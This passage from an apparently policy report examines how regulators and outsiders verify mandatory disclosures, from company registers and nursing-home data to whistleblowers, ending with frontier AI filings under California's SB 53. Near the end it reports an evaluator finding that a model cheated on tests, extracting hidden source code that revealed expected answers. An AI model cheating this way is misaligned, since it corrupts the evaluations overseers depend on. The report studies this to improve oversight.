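The reports are probably accurate about transfers between committees and large television purchases, where someone else publishes a matching record. When a report names a donor, readers can be somewhat confident that the money came from that person's account, but much less confident that it belonged to that person. Nobody can give an error rate for the system as a whole, because the FEC has not drawn a random sample since the Carter administration.

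The best evidence on conduct is that members of Congress lost votes and spent more time at home after auditors exposed them. These were reactions to verified findings, and they don't establish that anyone's later campaign was cleaner. Congress then shut the audit programme down. Filing alone may still discourage some donations, because a candidate who must name a donor may refuse an embarrassing cheque. But the donor can give to a non-disclosing group instead, and the candidate's report will still be accurate.

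## Registers and health data before and after checks were added

Congress ended the random audits of House campaigns after one round, so we can't compare campaign reports from years with and without them. Two other disclosure duties come closer to allowing that comparison. The British government gave its company registrar the power to question filings it previously had to accept, and American health officials replaced nursing homes' own staffing figures with payroll records.

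### Companies House

British companies must tell Companies House, the state registrar, who their directors are, where their office is and, since 2016, who ultimately controls them. Until March 2024, the registrar had to accept almost any properly completed form. Staff could check that a filing had arrived and was complete, but they had no general power to ask whether it was true.

In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness searched the register of people who control companies and found about 4,000 listed as under two years old, including one who had not been born yet. One company director had a name that was Italian for "the chicken thief" and gave his occupation as fraudster. Many of the implausible ages were probably typing errors. A careful criminal would give an ordinary name and address, which a search for odd entries would not find.

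Lying to the registrar was already a crime. In 2013 Kevin Brewer, a businessman who wanted to show how easy it was, registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, then told Cable what he had done. He later did the same with other politicians. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000, and the government described the case as the first successful prosecution of its kind. Because Brewer had reported himself, his conviction probably did little to deter people who kept their false filings secret.

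The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 let Companies House query and reject filings, demand evidence and remove false entries. A company must now have an office where post will reach it. If it doesn't, the registrar can change its address to a default one and eventually strike the company off.

In Companies House's *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026), the registrar reports acting against more than 100,000 companies and rejecting thousands of suspicious filings. It has changed more than 140,000 company addresses since March 2024. The register evidently held many bad addresses, and officials now remove some of them. These figures count what officials did, and measuring what share of the remaining entries is false would require a random sample of companies.

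The act also requires identity checks. New directors have had to prove who they are since 18 November 2025, and Companies House (2025) gave existing directors and controllers a 12-month transition. Some 6 to 7 million people are expected to verify, and about 4.5 million are thought to have done so, according to the accountancy firm Hillier Hopkins' *Has Companies House ID verification worked?*

Fewer directors had finished the process, which requires them to prove their identity and receive a code that their company then files. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that only 47 per cent of directors had included their code in the company's yearly confirmation statement, and that the share of companies filing that statement on time had dropped to 55 per cent. Law Debenture sells services to companies that have to file, and some of the missing codes may not have been due yet.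 Still, the check seems to have delayed filings, at least at first. Companies House could treat a missed deadline as an offence, but it said it would not prosecute people for failing to verify during the transition, according to Harrison Drury's *Six months into Companies House identity verification process*.

The identity check would have stopped Brewer from appointing Cable, and it should keep most toddlers off the register. It can't establish that the person who passes it controls the company, because someone paid to be listed in another person's place can show her own genuine passport. Straw donors present the same problem, since their cheques are also genuine.

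### Nurses on the payroll

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, publishes star ratings, based partly on staffing, to help families choose a nursing home. Until April 2018, the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), relied on each home's own unverified staffing figures for the two weeks before an inspection. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* explains that homes could sometimes guess when inspectors were coming and bring in extra staff.

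CMS then switched to daily records based on payroll. Of more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower recorded staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12 per cent.

Some of that decrease may have nothing to do with false filings. CMS warned that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, and a trade group likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that the payroll records also showed a real rise in staffing around inspections, which disappeared after the inspectors left. A home could therefore have reported its two weeks truthfully and still given a misleading picture of the other fifty, much as American cities did by having cleaner air on monitored days. Daily payroll records make it harder to mislead in either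 way, but the 12 per cent decrease can't be divided between false filings and temporary rises in staffing.

The new records also showed daily variation in staffing that an average had hidden. A quarter of homes reported at least one day in the last three months of 2017 with no registered nurse at work, although the law requires one for eight hours a day. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17 per cent lower at weekends, and 38 per cent lower for registered nurses. At Beechtree, a home in Ithaca, New York, the payroll records matched what the home had reported before, but they also showed that an aide looked after eight residents on the best-staffed day and 18 on the worst.

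In 2018 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services announced that it would cut a nursing home's staffing rating to one star if the home went seven days in a quarter without a registered nurse. Afterwards, 27 per cent fewer homes reported days with no registered nurse, according to the US health department's inspector general. About 7 per cent more homes reported days when a nurse was there for less than the required eight hours, so some seem to have brought one in for part of a day. The inspector general took this as a sign of overall improvement. It probably was, though there was no comparison group and homes still submit the payroll figures themselves.

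An audit can show how far to trust those submissions. HHS OIG's *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) examined a sample of records for March 2024. The auditors estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 nurse hours without proper support, or 5 per cent of the total. The errors affected 42 per cent of registered nurses, by roughly 18 hours each. According to LeadingAge, a trade association, homes had counted meal breaks, training and hours that nobody worked, but had also left out some hours that nurses did work. Without the audit, CMS would not have known that errors were common but mostly small.

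### The falls that hospitals recorded

The same homes must tell CMS when a resident's fall causes a major injury, such as a broken hip. CMS still accepts these reports without verifying them, and uses them to publish a fall rate for each home, which also counts toward the home's star rating.

When an injured resident goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare and enters codes for the fall and the injury. The home must also report the fall in its discharge assessment. Researchers can match the bill to the assessment to check whether the home reported the fall.

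| Study | Period | Serious falls found in hospital records | Share that homes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghavi and colleagues | 2011–2015 | 150,828 | 57.5% |
| Sanghavi and Chen, long-stay residents only | 2011–2017 | 98,669 | 60.0% |
| HHS OIG | July 2022–June 2023 | 42,236 | 57% |

The first row comes from *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) and the last from *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025). The two shares are almost the same, though the studies selected falls somewhat differently. Reporting for long-stay residents rose from 63 per cent in the earlier study to 73 per cent in the later one, but the studies also defined a long stay differently, so the improvement may not be real.

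Unreported falls make some comparisons of published rates misleading. Suppose two homes each have 200 residents and ten serious falls. If one reports nine and the other three, their published rates are 4.5 and 1.5 per cent, and the home that reports fewer looks three times safer. In practice, homes with the lowest published rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that HHS OIG found, against about one-third for homes with the highest. One large home in New York had 13 such falls, reported three and held a five-star rating.

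Sanghavi and colleagues calculated a fall rate for each home from hospital bills and compared it with the published rate. The correlation was 0.22, so one rate accounts for about 5 per cent (0.22 squared) of the variation in the other.

It is harder to say how many of the omissions were deliberate. Homes reported 94.3 per cent of serious falls that had happened in the month before a resident arrived, which they had to learn about from relatives or medical records. They reported a much smaller share of falls in their own buildings. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that homes may under-report falls they could be blamed for, but also that paperwork may work better at admission than at discharge. Some homes recorded that a resident had fallen but not that the injury was serious, perhaps because they didn't know this when the ambulance left. CMS expects them to correct the assessment once they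 find out.

Underreporting was too widespread for a few dishonest homes to explain the total. About 70 per cent of homes reported fewer than four-fifths of their long-stay residents' serious falls, according to Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*. They also looked at pressure ulcers, which homes must report too. In states where homes reported a larger share of falls, they tended to report a smaller share of ulcers, which we wouldn't expect if some homes were candid about every injury and others about none.

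Whatever the motive for these omissions, CMS could have found them, because Medicare pays the hospital bills and CMS holds the data and can legally use it. It presumably also had staff who could match that data to the homes' reports, but it didn't use the data to correct the published rates. CMS agreed with HHS OIG's recommendations. It plans to add hospital records to the measure and has set up audits of selected homes' medical records. OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

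Staffing and falls data are useful to compare because the same organisations file both with the same regulator, and both appear on the same website. Families now see staffing figures in which an estimated 5 per cent of nurse hours are unsupported, next to a fall rate calculated from reports that omit more than two-fifths of the serious falls that can be checked.

### Late trial results

Matching records would add little for one American disclosure duty, because anyone can see when a filing is missing. A 2007 law requires companies and universities that run many kinds of drug and device trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, usually within a year of collecting the main data. They register each trial beforehand and enter its completion date, so readers can work out which results are late.

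In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in the Lancet in 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked every trial they could identify as due to report results. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 41 per cent. Including late submissions, the figure was 64 per cent. Compliance did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019, when the study's follow-up ended. Companies were much more likely than universities and other non-commercial sponsors to meet the deadline, and sponsors that ran many trials did better than those that ran few. This suggests some sponsors filed late because they lacked staff or experience, not because they had something to hide.

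The Food and Drug Administration can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor ignores a formal notice for 30 days. Both amounts are adjusted for inflation. The agency sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. By then it had sent more than 40 preliminary letters, and it has said that most of them were enough to make the sponsor comply. More than a thousand trials in the Lancet cohort had no results at all. By the end of 2024 the agency had sent only a handful of formal notices and had announced no fines.

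Goldacre's group also runs a public tracker that names late sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. In recent years it has shown that roughly a quarter of trials due to report results have not done so, a smaller share than in 2019. Being named may have prompted some sponsors to report, but trials that were late in 2019 have also had more time to do so.

Under the truth-telling condition, the chance that someone will notice a missing result is close to 100 per cent, but the expected fine is close to zero because the agency almost never pursues one. The remaining deterrent is embarrassment, which probably matters more to a large drug company than to a doctor with one old trial. The letters are more encouraging. If most recipients complied, the agency could probably have recovered many more results by sending more letters, at only the cost of postage.

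Results posted on time may still be inaccurate. Staff at the National Institutes of Health review submissions for obvious errors and inconsistencies before posting them, but don't compare them with patients' records.

### Pay gaps that nobody checks

British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay every year since 2018. They must give the mean and median differences, bonus figures, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. No official routinely compares the figures with the payroll, though in a private company a senior person signs a statement that they are accurate.

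In December 2017, before the first deadline, the Financial Times reported that about one in 20 companies that had filed had submitted statistically improbable data. Several claimed a gap of exactly zero on both the mean and the median. A median gap of zero is quite possible where most people earn the same hourly wage, but the mean gap depends on everyone's pay, including the chief executive's, and is almost never exactly zero.

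The duty nevertheless seems to have changed what employers paid. Emma Duchini, Stefania Simion, Arthur Turrell and Jack Blundell studied it in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*. They compared firms a little above 250 employees with firms a little below, before and after the duty began. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (change in the gap at firms above 250) − (change in the gap at firms below 250)

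Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a rise in the minimum wage. By this comparison, the duty closed nearly a fifth of the pay gap, so a gap of 15 pence in the pound would have shrunk to about 12. The wage data came from an official survey of earnings, not from the published gaps, so employers couldn't have produced the result by inventing their filings. A factory, by contrast, could reduce its total in the Toxics Release Inventory just by reporting less.

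The gap closed because men's pay grew more slowly. Women's pay did not rise noticeably. The estimate comes from firms near the threshold, so it may not hold for an employer with 50,000 staff.

Publicity may help explain why the gap narrowed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Duchini and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the employers most exposed to public scrutiny narrowed their gaps the most. Denmark made firms give pay statistics by sex to their own employees, without publishing them, and Bennedsen and colleagues found that the gap narrowed there too, again mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Austria introduced a similar internal report, but Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha found no effect on wages.

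The Equality and Human Rights Commission also wrote to employers that had missed the first deadline, and by August 2018 it said that every employer it had identified as covered had reported. American trial sponsors that missed their deadlines were much less likely to be contacted.

The form of the information probably helped as well. An employer calculates its pay gap from the whole payroll, using a method set by law, whereas a fall enters a nursing home's record only if someone there writes it down. An employer can still cheat, but payroll staff would usually have to know. We don't know how many employers have cheated, because nobody has checked a random sample of filings against payrolls. There is good evidence that the pay duty improved conduct, but very little on whether the filings are accurate. The evidence on nursing-home staffing is much stronger on accuracy than on conduct.

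The cost of responding may matter most. An employer can narrow its published pay gap and save money by giving men smaller rises. A nursing home has to pay for more nurses if it wants to report higher staffing honestly, and it needs staff to help residents out of bed if it wants fewer falls. Leaving a fall out of an assessment costs nothing unless someone compares the assessment with the hospital's bill.

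## False filings caught by employees, investors, rivals and journalists

When a nursing home doesn't report an injured resident's fall, the aide who helped the resident up still knows about it. Many false filings have a witness like this aide, and some also have an investor or rival who would profit from exposing them. If such people spoke up often enough, a disclosure duty might produce accurate filings even if the regulator never checked them.

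Securities law is a good test of this idea because it gives outsiders so much help. Listed American companies publish audited accounts in a standard form, which anyone can compare with last year's or a competitor's. Analysts read them for a living. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit from bad news. Shareholders who lose money because of a false statement can sue together in a class action, and their lawyers take a share of any settlement. Since 2010, the SEC has also been able to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

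### Who exposed the large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from a list of class actions and removed suits that courts had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million, or that looked weak for other reasons. All 216 remain allegations because the companies settled before a verdict.

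They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Why they might look, or speak |
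|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | They already know, but often pay for speaking |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Profit when the share price falls |
| Analysts | about 14% | Reputation |
| Journalists | 13% | A scoop |
| Industry regulators | 13% | They collect documents for other purposes |
| Auditors | 10.5% | A legal duty, but they may lose the client |
| SEC | 7% | A legal duty |
| Class action lawyers | 3% | A share of the settlement |
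| Shareholders | 3% | The value of their shares |

The short sellers' share is partly a guess because they rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them with a case whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke. Rivals are not among the main detectors.

About 30 per cent of the frauds in the table were exposed by bodies with some legal right to see the evidence. The SEC found only one in fourteen, which on its own would suggest that a regulator can leave detection to others. But industry regulators found another 13 per cent, sometimes by using their power to demand documents on matters unrelated to the accounts. Auditors, who see a company's books because the law requires an audit, found 10.5 per cent.

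Class action lawyers seldom discover a fraud. They usually sue after somebody else has found it and the share price has dropped. In the truth-telling condition, lawsuits therefore do more to raise S, the filer's other losses, than p, the chance of detection. The increase in S can be large. The median case in the sample cost the company and its agents $34 million in fines and settlements, compared with SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

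Money also affects who reports fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims, since the share of frivolous suits was lower in health care than elsewhere. The sample is small, though, with only 27 employee whistleblowers in all.

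Most of the 27 could not expect such a reward. Of those publicly named, 82 per cent alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly because they spoke up. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew. He bet against the company's shares until he realised that he was breaking insider-trading rules, then approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He received only a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

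Auditors also lose business when they expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors when someone else revealed the client's fraud.

In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave whistleblowers at listed companies more protection. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had any effect, but they had only about two years of later cases. Auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period. Congress had made auditors more independent of the managers they checked, and a new auditing standard had given them more responsibility for finding fraud.

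### The frauds nobody exposed

The table can't show how many frauds stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate that number. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron failed, all these clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers were also searching the same companies for another scandal.

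The study compares frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, then

share of frauds normally detected = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at former Andersen clients

Auditors helped expose 21 frauds in this period. The published ratio implies that seven were at the 353 former Andersen clients (2 per cent) and 14 at the 2,404 other companies (0.6 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.29. Corrections of accounts for more than clerical errors were much more common, with 168 cases, and the same calculation for them gives 0.34. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that normal scrutiny detects about a third of frauds, with a likely range of 24 to 45 per cent.

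Despite what happened at Enron, Andersen's clients appear to have been about as honest as other companies. In the three years before the collapse, they did not score significantly worse on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. In 2004 to 2006, once the extra attention on former Andersen clients had faded, the difference in how often fraud was exposed also mostly disappeared. If some of their frauds escaped even the extra scrutiny, the true detection rate is below a third.

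Seven frauds is a very small sample, and if two of them had stayed hidden, the first ratio would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. A nervous new auditor may also have insisted on correcting accounts that a calmer one would have approved, which would make normal detection look worse than it is.

Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They divide the 3.4 per cent of companies with a known alleged fraud by a detection rate of one-third. The detection rate they measured for securities fraud in general was 47 per cent, which would give about 7 per cent of companies. They prefer the one-third rate because the scrutiny after Enron concentrated on accounting and probably missed other kinds of concealment.

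Even so, roughly half to two-thirds of these frauds seem to have gone undetected, despite published accounts, compulsory audits, a well-known regulator and lawyers looking for clients. If the chance of being caught is one in three, a company that considers only its average gain or loss will lie unless being caught would cost it at least three times what the lie brings in. Without the SEC and the auditors, the chance of being caught would presumably be lower.

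### What an outsider needs

An employee, investor, rival or journalist can catch a false filing only if they can read it and know something ordinary readers don't, either from working inside the company or from comparing the company with others. They must also gain more than they lose by speaking up, and an authority must act on what they say.

Whether journalists expose a false filing depends heavily on what they gain from the story. A reporter gets little credit for finding a technical misstatement at an obscure company. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger penalties, the media's share of detections rose from 13 to 24 per cent. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times published ten of the 11 exposures that appeared in daily news outlets. The reporters who exposed George Santos's campaign accounts took a serious interest only after he had won his election.

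A regulator that receives a good tip may still fail to uncover the fraud, as the SEC did after the warnings about Madoff. A regulator that relies on informants still has to verify filings, but it checks fewer of them, so it can employ fewer inspectors than one that searches for false filings by itself. It needs staff who can tell a sound tip from a baseless grudge, and the power to obtain records that would show whether a filing is false.

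Most outsiders can't catch a false filing if it is confidential. Analysts can't notice an odd figure they never see, and rivals can't object to it. Even an employee might know that a test went badly but not what her company told the regulator about it. Only someone who knows both the result and the filing can recognise the lie, and if only six people know both, the company will suspect one of them when the regulator calls.

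### Pilots who report themselves

American aviation has a confidential reporting system that works well, but it requires much less of each report. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Only United had heard about the October incident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach people beyond a single airline.

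Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report an incident or a hazard to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Two analysts look at each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the names and destroys the original, and the FAA is not allowed to ask who sent it.

People who report an incident also get some protection if the FAA learns of it another way. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for unintentionally breaking a rule if she reported the incident within ten days, it involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting helps explain why this appeals to pilots. The FAA does punish pilots, so one who thinks radar may have recorded her mistake has good reason to spend half an hour filling in a form.

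By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. It can pass on a report without knowing whether it is true, because the recipients can check the hazard themselves and a false report would waste only a little of their time. When a report described two charts that showed a holding pattern in different directions, an FAA office compared the charts, confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. After a report about taxiing procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport found that a controller had given the wrong instructions.

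The same reports can't show how often anything happens. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and more than 8,800 a month in 2023. The number rose because more people knew about the system, trusted it and found it easier to use, not because flying became 22 times more dangerous. If reports of a particular mistake double in a year, the mistake may have become twice as common, or pilots may have become twice as willing to admit it. The FAA therefore advises against using the data for trends, and warns that the details may be wrong too. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far turbulence made them drop often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure.

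NASA tried to measure incident rates with a separate survey that asked pilots how many flights they had made and how many incidents they had seen. This should have reduced the bias that arises when only some people choose to report, but many of the answers were not credible. A review by the National Academies found that some airline pilots claimed 300 to 650 flights in 60 days, when even 150 would have been unlikely. According to the report, described in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009), the data should not be used to measure rates or trends in safety.

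A legislature could copy the aviation system to learn about hazards it doesn't yet know about. That system would be a poor model for a duty to report how dangerous a particular product is, because the reader of that filing needs it to be true.

### Who could expose a false AI filing

Frontier developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports, so outsiders can compare these with what the companies do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this before making its allegations against a developer. Comparing developers with each other is harder because only a few companies train frontier models, and each can choose its own tests. An analyst who reads the accounts of hundreds of companies, by contrast, soon learns what a normal figure looks like. Rival developers understand the tests best, but a company that accuses a competitor of publishing a misleading safety report invites scrutiny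 of its own.

Almost everyone in a position to spot a false statement in the confidential summaries of internal-use risk is an employee, and California gives employees little to gain from reporting one. SB 53 doesn't let the public sue over a false filing, so law firms have no reason to look for one. The act also doesn't offer informants a share of the penalty, and 30 per cent of the $1 million maximum would be only $300,000. The successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected $46.7 million on average. An employee who owns shares in her company could lose more than $300,000 if her report delayed a model. Short sellers can't bet directly against a private developer, and one safety report may hardly move a giant listed company's share price.

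SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" from retaliation, according to the National Law Review. These employees are the most likely to have seen the evidence behind a summary. An engineer who comes across a bad result while doing another job may fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her, because it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can violate SB 53.

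A covered employee may also report a danger even if no law has been broken. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that her employer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's digest, she may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Her employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. If it retaliates and she sues successfully, a court can order it to pay her legal fees.

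Journalists are not on the list, so an employee who goes to a newspaper can't count on the act to override her confidentiality agreement. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list either, although it holds the summaries she might want to correct. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the office, but the act doesn't require the office to review reports from the public.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. A report could lead the company to correct an honest mistake before it files its summary. The channel is less useful if the managers who receive the report are the ones who softened the summary.

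Official evidence on whether employees use these protections will come mainly from the Attorney General, who must report each year on their disclosures, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Both will publish only anonymous totals, and the public records law exempts the employees' own reports. NASA also removes names, but it publishes what pilots describe so that other pilots can learn from it. California would find that harder because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident might identify the company and perhaps the person who reported it.

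## Which frontier AI disclosures an outsider can check

An employee may know from her own work that a filing is false, but outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes, how its products behave and whatever else it agrees to show them. They can rarely prove a claim about a frontier model, but they can sometimes find evidence against it. A claim is easier to believe when people have looked for such evidence and found none. For each disclosure, it therefore helps to ask what evidence could contradict it and who could obtain that evidence.

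### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest count of what AI companies disclose, scored 13 companies on whether they adequately disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

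| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Whether test questions also appeared in the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
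| How it protects the model's weights from theft | 8 |
| The level of risk it would treat as too high | 7 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |

Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results because they help to sell the product, while risk results could help someone sue.

The average in the previous edition was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret, partly because the criteria changed, as Stanford (2025) warned. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. Also, all 14 companies in the 2024 edition wrote their own reports, while only seven did in 2025, and the researchers had to search public sources for the other six. Some companies did become more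 secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

The index measures only how complete a company's disclosures are, so a company could score 100 with false ones. It also covers models that were current in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made developers more open.

### Frameworks and promises

A frontier AI framework is the easiest disclosure to check, at least to confirm that it exists. Anyone can read it on the developer's website, compare it with the ten matters SB 53 lists, and save a copy in case the wording changes. But readers can't see what the developer redacted or tell whether it had a good reason.

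It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the developer follows its framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before each release and publish the results. If it releases a model without publishing a result, anyone can see the breach. But a published result shows outsiders only that the developer claims to have run the test. They would need dated logs to confirm that it ran the test before deciding to release the model, and perhaps meeting minutes to confirm that the people deciding had read the result.

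In many frameworks, developers also make promises that depend on a threshold. For example, a developer may promise to add safeguards if a model becomes capable enough to help a novice make a weapon. If the developer measures the model as slightly below the threshold, it owes no extra safeguards, so an outsider can't check the promise without checking the measurement.

### Training compute

Training compute helps decide who has to file at all. An outsider can estimate it with simple arithmetic:

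operations ≈ chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, training takes about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 applies. At 20 per cent, it takes about 0.9 × 10^26, and the developer is below the threshold. A journalist might learn the number of chips and the dates from suppliers or former staff, but she would have to guess the chips' average speed.

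Another firm often has a second record of the computing a developer used. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the firm that provides their computing, and that firm's bills show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside firm has such bills.

The uncertainty matters less for the largest developers, which would probably be above the threshold on any reasonable estimate. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models used the most compute, according to estimates by the research group Epoch, also disclose the least about it. Companies near the threshold are harder to judge, and an understated figure could remove their duty to file.

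### One model, several scores

An outsider may not be able to check a capability score just by measuring it again. The score also depends on how the tester ran the test, and two careful testers can get very different numbers from the same model.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated.

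| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all three describe the same model. There is a case for each rule. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task properly, but it may have been able to, and finding a hidden answer takes a worrying kind of skill. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that judgement, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle figure's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

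METR did not treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An experienced outside tester with unusual access therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

The software around a model can affect its result as much as the scoring method. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that send the game to the model and return its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's private reasoning and condensing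 long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Those are the best results from each harness, but they come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to maximum in both, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, so the choice of harness made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize treats the standard result as a comparison of models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter result as a measure of how well a model performs with the tools its maker designed for it.

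Correct figures can mislead when compared. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which suggests a huge leap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

Because a model's score depends on how it is tested, a developer can influence the score it discloses without lying. It wants the set-up that produces the highest score when it advertises a model, but may prefer a lower score when it tells a state how dangerous the model is. The Attorney General could argue that a bare score was misleading, but a developer that described its set-up would have a good defence, even if a better set-up would have shown much more danger. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring the details needed to repeat the test, including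 the exact version of the model, the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. The regulator should also ask whether the model had seen the questions in training, since a high score may then show only that it remembers the answers. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed whether their models had seen the questions.

### Why the released product may be the wrong thing to test

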